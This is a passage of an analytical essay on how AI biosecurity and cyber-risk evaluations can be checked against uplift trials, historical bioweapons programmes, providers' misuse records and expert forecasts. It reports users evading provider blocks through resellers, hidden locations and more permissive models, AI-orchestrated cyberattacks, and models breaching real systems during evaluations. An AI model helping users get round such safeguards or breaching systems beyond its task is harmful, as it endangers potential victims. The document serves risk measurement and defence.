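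Repeated trials are informative only if researchers can compare them. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies and describes ways to make trials comparable, including shared libraries of standard tasks and infrastructure that records which version of everything a trial used. SecureBio reports that Active Site is planning follow-up trials on other threat models. In computer security, RAND's human uplift study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), recommends a shared database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity. Such a database could connect trial results to real attacks, an option that biology lacks.

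### Correlates of uplift

Vaccine researchers face a similar problem. Waiting to see who falls ill makes a trial slow and expensive, so they look for a correlate of protection, such as an antibody level that predicts who will be protected. Later studies can then measure antibodies instead. SecureBio's "correlates of uplift" would serve the same purpose for AI, using test results to predict how much a model would help people in a laboratory.

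*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives the idea a simple mathematical form. Write $U$ for a model's uplift in a trial and $B_1, \dots, B_k$ for its scores on $k$ benchmarks. Researchers would estimate the weights in

$$U = \beta_0 + \beta_1 B_1 + \dots + \beta_k B_k$$

from models that have been through trials, then use the weights to predict the uplift of new models from their scores alone. They would save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crossed a limit.

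The difficulty is the small number of data points. Each model in a trial supplies one value of $U$, and estimating the weights for five benchmarks takes at least six models. In practice it would take many more, because benchmark scores rise and fall together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The Cambridge trial supplies at most one value, since participants switched freely between models. That value is also imprecise, with an upper limit eleven times the lower one.

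Telling two models apart takes a large trial. Suppose that 15% of novices succeed with one model and 25% with another. By the power formula above, a trial would need

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{0.10^2} \approx 247$$

people for each model, more than three times as many as either group in Cambridge. METR points out that adding a model to an existing trial is straightforward, because most of the cost is fixed, but the extra participants still have to come from somewhere.

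Anthropic's virus-reconstruction exercise comes closest to providing a series of results across models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists ratios of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Scores on almost any benchmark rose over the same period, so almost any benchmark would correlate well with these three ratios. A convincing proxy would have to predict exceptions, such as a model that scores well on general tests but helps novices less than an older model does.

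SecureBio suggests recording where participants fail in order to get more information from each trial. If many participants go wrong at the same step because of a model's advice, researchers can write test questions about that step and give them to every new model. One trial then yields dozens of small comparisons. This requires complete transcripts and notebooks, a record of each participant's progress, and questions that match the actual points of failure. Randomly assigning models to participants would also help, so that the most capable participants don't all end up with the same model.

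The work on DNA assembly is an early attempt, and it leads to a prediction that a new trial could test. If 2026 models get the plan right and the 41% success rate at the bench holds for everyone who requests materials, about 25 people in a group of 77 should complete the task, compared with 12 in 2025. A count near 12 would mean that the questions about planning correlate poorly with success at the bench, or that the 41% reflected the talents of the 29 people who requested materials in 2025. Researchers would have to publish the prediction before the trial starts, because afterwards they could easily find some benchmark that fits the result.

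Even a good correlate of uplift would be weaker than the medical correlates it is modeled on. Vaccine trials record real illness, so an antibody level that predicts their results predicts an outcome that matters in itself. An uplift trial records whether volunteers finish harmless tasks, and it can't show whether those are the tasks that have stopped attackers.

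## What can past weapons programmes and attacks tell us?

People tried to make biological weapons long before AI models could help them. Most attempts failed and a few succeeded. If a hazard proxy measures a real bottleneck, that bottleneck should help explain which attempts failed. This kind of check is called retrodiction, which means comparing what a theory implies about past events with what happened. It lets researchers use history as a substitute criterion.

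Some proxies test practical knowledge of laboratory work. Their designers assume that a lack of this knowledge stops most would-be attackers. If they are right, rich groups without specialists should have failed in the past, and specialists should have got further with less money. If groups full of specialists had failed because the police kept interrupting them, these proxies would be testing something less important, however well they ranked AI models.

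### Four attempts before AI

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for decades, and continued it in secret after signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, spent years working on biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. The Rajneeshees, followers of a religious leader in Oregon, spread salmonella in a nearby town in 1984. In 2001, somebody posted anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress.

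*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) debates the Soviet record and briefly discusses the Rajneeshees. The table's entry on Aum follows Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with leading members of the sect conducted for Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The account of the letters comes from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

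| | Soviet programme | Aum Shinrikyo | Rajneeshees | Anthrax letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Many state facilities and enormous funds | Millions of dollars; about 10,000 members in Japan | Those of a religious commune | Sophisticated laboratory equipment |
| Expertise | A long national tradition in the relevant sciences | A lead biologist trained in virology but not in work with bacteria | Little | Specialist |
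| Organisation | Secret, fragmented, with constant political interference | An inner circle of about a dozen, subject to the leader's whims | A small group of followers | One perpetrator, according to investigators |
| Outcome | Weapons using known agents, but none using genetically engineered ones | No known casualties from biological attacks | Hundreds ill, nobody killed | Five killed, 17 others infected |
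| Cause of failure | Secrecy and fragmentation stopped knowledge from spreading | Probably never obtained a harmful organism, and faced many further obstacles | Did not fail, but never built a mass-casualty weapon | Did not fail |

Differences in funding explain these outcomes poorly. Aum spent millions and apparently harmed nobody with biology, while one trained person killed five people with the anthrax letters. Hands-on expertise explains the outcomes better, because the Soviet Union and the sender of the letters had it and Aum mostly did not. But the sender also had a specialist laboratory, so we can't tell from this case whether skill or access to equipment made the difference. The Rajneeshees made hundreds of people ill without much expertise, so they fit the pattern only if their attack counts as a failure.

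Aum is a better comparison because it also worked on chemical weapons. Its chemical and biological programmes shared a leader, funds and a need for secrecy, but its sarin killed people while its biological weapons did not. Richard Danzig, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The comparison is imperfect because Aum also failed to assassinate people with other chemical agents, and its chemists may simply have been better than its biologists.

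### The case for hands-on skill and organisation

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail to produce a weapon. She later compared the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's in a book of the same name. She interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes and did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan.

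Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most telling example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a transfer between two Soviet sites. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff couldn't make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions then took three more years. The whole transfer took five years, and the result still differed from the original.

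She explains such delays by distinguishing several places where tacit knowledge is held. Individuals have skills, some of which they don't know they have. A team has communal knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations also develop habits that help or hinder learning. Eden and colleagues describe a case outside biology in which the American government had trouble reproducing a foam used in Trident missile warheads after specialists retired.

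Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to build up and share. Soviet facilities that made progress could not easily pass it on to others, and some staff faked results. When police arrested three Aum leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the sect feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It lost more of its practical knowledge in a later move from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI makes much difference to this. She argues that novices can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice has to be adapted to the user's own equipment and materials. The Cambridge laboratory trial supports her first point, since many participants followed plans that could not have worked. But Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

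### The case that people can write it down or learn it

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey reject the assumption that weapons development requires tacit knowledge. Their main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, explains that he had no scientific training and learned largely from the internet. He had to choose between methods and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong, skills that people often call tacit. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

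They also divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities that a model might put into words. In their tests, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a laboratory procedure for recovering a live virus.

Breivik's case shows that a persistent amateur can learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But he succeeded in chemistry, where Danzig would expect a recipe to help more. Nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up, so his case is weak evidence of an amateur's usual chances. The tests show that models can express the guidance, but not that a novice could carry it out. And if tacit knowledge is defined as whatever nobody can put into words, a model that puts some of it into words shows only that this part was never tacit.

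Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, who criticise the idea of a "tacit knowledge barrier", rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it.

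The critics' evidence that basic skills are common includes the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Most of these students presumably had teachers and a working laboratory, which a lone attacker might lack. The number of people with basic skills also doesn't show whether those skills are enough for an attack. The critics can show that only with a threat model that specifies every step of the simplest route.

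Others think AI may replace some kinds of tacit knowledge but not others. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds: physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette; tips that experts could write down but usually don't; and knowledge spread across several specialities. It predicts that AI will help with the last two and leave physical skill largely untouched. It suggests that Seiichi Endo, Aum's lead biologist, might have succeeded with an AI laboratory assistant. Bleek gives reasons to doubt this, because he thinks several other obstacles would have stopped Aum even if it had overcome the first.

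Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology had already eroded parts of tacit knowledge before today's chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can now troubleshoot by live audio and video. This weakens the comparison with the Soviet plant, whose staff had instructions they couldn't ask questions of. A model that troubleshoots over live video is more like the visiting scientists than like the documents they had sent ahead, but the Soviet case can't show whether it is enough like them to pass on tacit knowledge.

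### What each side would need a proxy to test

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, even an excellent written exam doesn't test most of what stops attackers. A better proxy would be a study that follows teams for months as they use unfamiliar equipment in several connected stages of harmless work, and records how often they notice a model's mistakes. She recommends collecting data on what scientists accomplish, and where they struggle, when they use AI in their own experiments.

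Brent and McKelvey want tests of whether a model can guide someone through each step of a technical project. If they are right, long conversations with a model could reveal much of the risk without a laboratory. Jia and colleagues' view implies that a test of basic technique would add little, because people can learn that anyway. A test of adapting procedures and diagnosing unfamiliar failures would be more useful, provided that the simplest route requires those skills.

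An experiment with a harmless procedure could help decide between these views. Researchers could give novices correct written instructions and randomly assign them to a laboratory like the one where the instructions were written or one with different equipment. Half the novices in each laboratory would also have an AI model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account predicts much lower success in the unfamiliar laboratory, with or without AI. If the model removed most of that difference, the result would be strong evidence for her critics. Zhang and colleagues already interpret their novices' gains as a sign that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their tasks were on a computer, so they could not test whether this holds in a laboratory.

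People disagree partly because they are considering different threats. In her roundtable reply, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines a working biological weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and she stresses how hard it is to produce, scale up and deliver one. GovAI models individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and states that anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis. The hardest steps may differ between these threats, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

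### How much can so few cases support?

With only a few cases, an irrelevant factor can easily appear to explain everything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares five programmes and uses eight main factors, including management style, foreign help and political priority. Suppose a factor has no effect and is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable in each programme. It has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. The chance that at least one of eight such factors does so is

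$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^8 \approx 0.22.$$

She also argues that the factors work in combination, which creates more ways to fit the same five outcomes. Her evidence is stronger than this count suggests, because she can sometimes trace what happened within a case. At the Soviet plant, for example, the visitors brought the missing knowledge. But the same history can support opposite explanations. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for Eden and colleagues, suggests that the Soviet programme's fragmentation helped its scientists by protecting them from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that these scientists had little autonomy. She adds that South Africa's scientists had plenty and still failed, because their director used his freedom for personal gain.

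Even the outcomes are disputed. Hymans objects that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never clearly defines success. The book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, yet an accidental anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the leak was an accident involving an unfinished product. That is a fair answer in a history of military weapons, but a hazard proxy is meant to measure harm, and terrorists may not need a weapon that meets an army's requirements. Hymans also points out that South Africa's programme, which she counts as a failure, produced the assassination weapons it was asked for.

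The known cases are unrepresentative because they leave out most amateurs who gave up early and any programme that stayed secret. The existing records are also poor. Bleek reports that Japanese investigators paid more attention to Aum's chemical weapons, which had killed people, and that nobody seems to have questioned the group's leading members in detail about the biological programme until Danzig's team did. Some explanations for the biological programme's failure are still informed guesses.

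Many countries and groups with the means to use biological weapons may never have tried. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) considers lack of skill, a taboo against these weapons, and the existence of nuclear weapons as reasons why states have hardly used them since the Second World War. A hazard proxy is relevant only to lack of skill.

State programmes are an uncertain guide to what lone attackers could do. Someone working alone doesn't need to transfer knowledge between factories, but also has no colleagues to supply missing skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley acknowledges that Aum, her only terrorist case, had the resources and stability to operate more like a state than most terrorist groups do. The anthrax letters are closer to a lone attack, but their sender was a specialist with advanced equipment. None of the four cases shows how far an isolated novice could get towards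 a mass-casualty weapon.

### A missing bottleneck and an unknown effect

Despite these problems, past cases can still reveal gaps in a proxy. Aum had to hide its work, and it dismantled its facilities merely because it feared a police raid. A virology exam doesn't test whether anyone could keep such a project secret. It also doesn't test whether people could coordinate several stages of work, which even states found difficult. GovAI used historical cases to help identify barriers to an attack, and it counts planning an operation and avoiding detection separately from laboratory skill.

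Finding a gap doesn't reveal how much AI would help at that point. Suppose an attack requires four steps and a group has a 20% chance of completing each one. Its overall chance of success is

$$0.2^4 = 0.0016,$$

or 0.16%. If AI made one step certain, the chance would rise fivefold, to 0.8%, and the group would still almost certainly fail. Now suppose that three of the steps were easy all along and the fourth had a 0.16% chance of success. The overall chance without AI is the same, but a model that made the fourth step certain would make the attack certain too.

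A single failure is equally likely in both situations, so it can't distinguish them. Aum seems closer to the first, because Bleek calls its failure "over determined", meaning that any one of several obstacles would have stopped the group. Even if historians agreed on which step was hardest and how often people failed at it, they would know only the failure rate without AI. A model might raise the chance of success at that step from 20% to 21% or to 90%, and the historical record would be the same.

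Other technology can also remove a bottleneck that history has correctly identified. Li and colleagues defended WMDP's focus on knowledge partly by arguing that automation and outsourcing might make equipment and materials less of an obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to such arguments that people have predicted easier biological weapons with each new technology since the 1980s. Those predictions are a good reason to demand evidence, but they can't show that the next technology will make no difference.

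*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory built by researchers in Shanghai in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. People still prepared the supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, so they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work this way. But the person making the request needs less practical skill, so testing the language model alone would miss part of the help such a laboratory provides.

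## What do records of actual misuse show?

Misuse telemetry, the records of AI providers and security agencies, is the only substitute criterion that covers hostile people using real models. Past weapons programmes didn't use AI, and the participants in uplift trials aren't attackers. In computer security, researchers can at least try to compare test scores with real outcomes.

### How a case gets into the record

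A provider's record starts with automatic filters that flag conversations resembling known kinds of misuse. Investigators examine some of the flagged accounts, link them to others and judge what the users were doing. The provider bans the accounts it considers malicious and may later publish a few of the cases. Outside researchers see only the published cases, which aren't a representative sample of misuse.

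Careless users are more likely to be detected. People who reveal a malicious aim are often less sophisticated, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. More capable users split their work across many sessions or give it a plausible purpose. Some reach a model through services that don't retain conversations, which leaves investigators little to search. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves the developer no record.

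Investigations favour cases with plenty of detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses only banned accounts whose activity Anthropic knew well enough to classify. Once a company bans an account, it usually can't see whether the user gave up, moved to another company's model or carried out the plan. Anthropic also published the cases it found most notable and novel, and it warns that they aren't typical. The share of state-backed groups among these cases, for example, doesn't indicate their share among all malicious users.

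Changes in how a provider detects misuse can look like changes in misuse. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in each of two years, and the provider catches and bans 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second. Bans double from 100 to 200 although misuse has stayed the same.

### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The company believes no other private firm had published such evidence before.

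| User | Subject of the work | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists on a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional blocks | Altering a mosquito-borne virus | None with a funding application, which a filter blocked; later, editing of research documents |
| A researcher who hid their location | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Several weeks of planning, data analysis and editing, on weak models only |
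| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | How poxviruses evade the immune system | A complete funding application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom components, with medical aims | Building the catalogue and a tool for designing new molecules |
| A researcher in a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins | Design work, and progress reports that the researcher wanted kept vague |

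Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm, and it concedes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both peaceful and harmful uses. The same experiments might lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. Scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service would have to hide their location, which looks suspicious, even for harmless work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

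The cases therefore show that people doing sensitive research want these models and will evade controls to get them. None of the cases includes a weapon, a victim or a comparison with what the scientists would have done without AI. Anthropic does not read them as evidence of an imminent threat. Its estimate that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help comes from reading the conversations, without the control group that an uplift trial would have.

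Telemetry can sometimes record a physical outcome. The same report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired one and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. A biological project could leave similar traces, because people often seek help when an experiment goes wrong. Such a request would be better evidence of a project's progress than a funding application.

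A good test could look worthless if users shift to less protected models, as they did in two cases. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. The operator of the virologists' platform sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

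Far more cases are available from computer security. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

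Security analysts often judge attackers by their technical skill or by how many methods they use. Here, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation ($0.28^2 = 0.078$). The correlation for the number of methods was 0.27. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous users now differ from others in their use of orchestration, which means building software around a model so that it carries out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. Their main example is an espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, which received the maximum score of 100 although it used 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users.

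The evidence about skill is stronger than the evidence about orchestration. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count it across the 832 accounts, and their claim about orchestration depends heavily on that one group. The result about skill is a proper statistical finding, but it covers only people who got caught, so it misses skilled attackers who hid their work or used another company's model.

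The risk score also doesn't measure harm. Guru and colleagues state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and because they add the components instead of multiplying them, a user with no known victim can still receive a high score. A perfect match between a hazard proxy and these scores would show that the proxy identifies the users Anthropic thinks deserve attention, but wouldn't show that it predicts damage.

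Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more, while accepting that better detection may have contributed. It is possible to work out how much better detection would have had to become to explain the whole rise. Let $d_H$ be the chance that Anthropic catches and records a user at medium risk or above, and $d_L$ the chance for a low-risk user. Then

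$$\text{recorded odds} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{d_H}{d_L}.$$

The recorded odds went from $0.335/0.665 = 0.50$ to $0.561/0.439 = 1.28$. If the true odds stayed the same, $d_H/d_L$ must have grown by a factor of about 2.5. That is a large change for six months, but not an absurd one for a company trying to get better at catching its worst users.

These accounts give mixed support to AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges. If orchestration matters as much as Guru and colleagues think, a range is a better proxy than a quiz, because a model has to connect many steps to complete a range. But only 54 of the 832 users had a model help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most users wanted help with preparation, especially writing malicious software. The 54 did have a higher average risk score, at 56.4 compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

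### Test scores and attacks in 2026

Results on the ranges improved quickly in 2026. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across its attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's results for the much harder Zero Energy range followed in December. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, though a setup error had given the model a head start.

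Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had seen a comparable increase in cyberattacks by 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) described much the same position on 3 November. Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

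The November statements can both be true. The agency may have needed weeks to recognise a rise that had already begun. AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total number of attacks barely changes, if attackers who used to work by hand switch to AI.

The autumn rise in attacks is weak evidence that range scores predict misuse, even though it followed a jump in scores in April and a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that AI would transform hacking within months. AISI published the Zero Energy result after the rise, so only the earlier scores could have predicted it, and attackers probably weren't using the model with the highest of those scores, Mythos Preview. Anthropic never released that model to the general public. It reports no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models up to August, and the cyber cases it published involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet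 and Opus models. The NCSC attributed the attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

The leading model's score on the ranges could be an early warning if models that attackers can get reach the same level later. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by six to ten months, and the gap has since narrowed. A delay of about five months from April would match the rise that the NCSC dates to September. But nobody published that delay as a forecast, and a delay of four to ten months, chosen afterwards, could match a rise at any time from August 2026 to February 2027. AISI also cautioned that its comparison did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

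The attackers' methods are more informative than the timing. Martin reports the NCSC's view that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the models found routes that AISI's designers had not planted. If that ability had been driving real attacks, investigators would probably have seen some unfamiliar methods. The autumn attacks more closely resemble The Last Ones, which AISI built to represent a small, weakly defended network. Many of the victims had neglected basic precautions, so AISI's usual caveat that its ranges have no active defenders may matter less in these cases.

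Even so, the ranges and the attacks overlap only partly. The ranges start from initial access to a network, and much of what attackers did this autumn comes before that point. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC described automated attempts to exploit systems exposed to the internet.

None of this is predictive validation, which would require comparing models with different scores and different outcomes. The records show only that range scores rose and then attacks rose. Anything else that grew during 2026 would fit the rise in attacks equally well. The rise counts somewhat in the ranges' favour, because a fall would have counted somewhat against them, but it would not have surprised someone who tracked only the price of hacking software.

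### Cheaper, resold, better noticed or more often reported

A cyber range roughly measures the share of attack attempts that succeed. The NCSC's description of cheap, tireless attacks is mostly about the number of attempts, which several things could have increased even if the leading models' scores had not changed.

Cheaper open models are one possible explanation for the rise in attacks. If a model of unchanged ability becomes ten times cheaper to run, the same budget pays for ten times as many attempts. To show that better open models caused the rise, researchers would need to find that attacks increased after particular models were released, and that those models did better on the ranges than their predecessors. If attacks increased after price cuts instead, range scores would be the wrong measure to track.

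A growing market in resold access would also raise the number of attempts by letting more people use existing models. Anthropic describes a criminal who stole a key, the credential that lets software use a paid model, and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks. Free attack software could also increase attempts by supplying ready-made orchestration. One such package, PentAGI, appears both in Anthropic's report and in the NCSC's list of tools used in the recent attacks.

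Better detection could account for part of the rise. Martin reports that these tools are noisy and so easy to detect. An analyst who has learned to recognise them will now record an AI-assisted attack where a year ago they might have recorded only a network scan. Researchers could check for this by searching old logs for traces of these tools. They could also leave decoy computers exposed to the internet and monitor them in the same way for years, so that closer observation could not explain any increase in attacks.

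More reporting would have a similar effect. The NCSC depends partly on organisations to report incidents, and by November officials had spent months telling them to expect AI-enabled attacks. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security companies say they have had to turn clients away and blame AI, though others disagree. Demand for their services doesn't depend on anyone correctly identifying AI in a log, but it may reflect worry as well as attacks.

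Faisal reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, which victims notice whether or not they are looking for AI, so better detection and reporting probably don't explain the entire rise. Cheap models, resold access and free attack software are harder to rule out as explanations. All of them are compatible with AI having caused real damage, and they cast doubt only on whether the leading models' range scores predicted it.

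### When is an attack AI's doing?

Showing that attackers used AI is often easier than showing what difference it made. One of Anthropic's cases concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts. An affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were breaking into exposed systems and selling what they found before AI. Nobody knows how many of the 200 customers this affiliate would have reached without AI.

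Suppose a gang breaks into 30 companies in a year with AI and would have broken into 20 without it. AI added 10 break-ins, but a register of incidents involving AI would show 30. Investigators could not work out how many AI added by examining each case more closely, because the gang used AI in all 30. They would need to know how many companies similar gangs without AI broke into over the same year.

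Anthropic and the NCSC also describe AI's part differently. Anthropic argues that individuals now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. According to Martin, the NCSC holds that the AI agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Both could be right if AI mainly supplies labour. The two views would still lead to different entries in a database, because an analyst who recorded new methods would put AI's contribution close to zero, while one who counted victims might find it very large.

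Attribution was simpler in some incidents over the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them used basic means, such as exposed credentials. The developers should know which model was responsible, when it happened and what the model had been told to do. However, no hostile person chose the target, so these incidents provide evidence about what the models can do but little evidence about who would misuse them.

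### The data a proper test would need

A provider usually knows which model an attacker used, but not what happened to the victim. The victim knows about the damage, but seldom which model was behind it. To test predictive validity, researchers need both facts about the same attack, along with some others:

- the exact model and version, whether its safeguards were working, and what software the attacker ran around it;
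- the date of the attack, and the date on which attackers could first obtain the model;
- the model's score on a fixed test, which evaluators recorded before the attack;
- the outcome, in a unit that doesn't change, such as hours of downtime or the cost of recovery;
- failed attempts, and comparable attacks without AI.

Evaluators would have to include the models attackers choose, which means running their ranges on cheap open models combined with the popular attack software. They would also need scores with safeguards on and off. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score lower on a combined index of biology tests than older models from the same family because they refuse more questions. AISI's Zero Energy result was obtained with safeguards off, so it is a reasonable guide to what someone could do after defeating the safeguards, but a poor guide to what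 an ordinary account allows.

With such records, researchers could fit a model like

$$\ln \mathrm{E}[Y_{mt}] = \ln A_{mt} + \alpha_t + \beta S_m + \gamma D_{mt}.$$

Here $Y_{mt}$ is the number of successful attacks with model $m$ in month $t$, $A_{mt}$ is the number of attempts, and $S_m$ is the model's score. The term $\alpha_t$ captures anything that affects all models equally in a given month, such as a burst of reporting. $D_{mt}$ is the average strength of the targets' defences, which matters because attackers with better models may choose harder targets. A positive $\beta$ would mean that attempts with higher-scoring models succeed more often. If $\beta$ were 0.03 per percentage point, attempts with a model that scored 20 points higher would succeed $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$ times as often against similar targets.

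Without $A_{mt}$, the equation would predict total attacks, including those that happen only because a model is cheap. Either version would fail if detection differed between models, as it does between Claude and an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. Counts from victims and decoy computers avoid that problem if investigators can identify the model. The shared database that RAND's cyber uplift study recommended could hold both kinds of record.

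### From cyber to biology

Some of what the cyber record shows about access probably applies to biology too. Anthropic's biology cases already involve resellers, hidden locations and a switch to less protected models. Biosecurity researchers should therefore expect people with harmful aims to use whatever model they can get, and should test more than the leading models. They should also expect a delay between a capable model's release and any recorded misuse. In early November, observers had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of new software flaws, even though cyberattacks take only hours. Biological projects are far slower, so providers' records could show no rise in misuse for much longer.

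The link between scores and harm does not transfer easily from cybersecurity to biology. SecureBio explains that a model can find a software weakness, write the code to exploit it and operate inside the network by itself. In biology, somebody still has to do the physical work. Even an excellent correlation between cyber range scores and break-ins would leave the physical work untested, and it would give no reason to trust a virology exam as a proxy for biological harm.

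The advantages that the NCSC credits to AI would also matter less in biology. A program that fails to break into one network can try another within seconds and with little extra effort, so a fast, persistent program can have many victims even if its success rate is low. A person whose experiment fails may lose weeks of work and supplies that are hard to replace. Even if AI suggests the next attempt immediately, the person still has to wait for the cells to grow.

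With luck, there will never be an AI-assisted biological attack to record. Providers could instead record how far each worrying project got, which model its members used, and whether they returned with laboratory results. In time, researchers could check whether projects with higher-scoring models progressed faster. Most of the scientists involved would probably be doing legitimate work, so the comparison would be evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists with sensitive research. It would be much weaker evidence about amateurs, and a provider that bans an account for good reason would lose track of the project just when its outcome mattered most.

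## Can expert forecasts turn test scores into estimates of risk?

Expert judgement is the only substitute criterion that directly supplies a probability of attack. Researchers ask specialists for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely an event is if a stated result occurs. They might ask how likely a large human-caused epidemic would be in 2028 if an AI model had matched the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The answer links a test score to an estimated risk, which a government can compare with other risks it already manages. But nobody has observed an AI-enabled attack, so the value of the estimate depends on how well the specialists can forecast one without past cases to learn from.

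### From 0.3% to 1.5%

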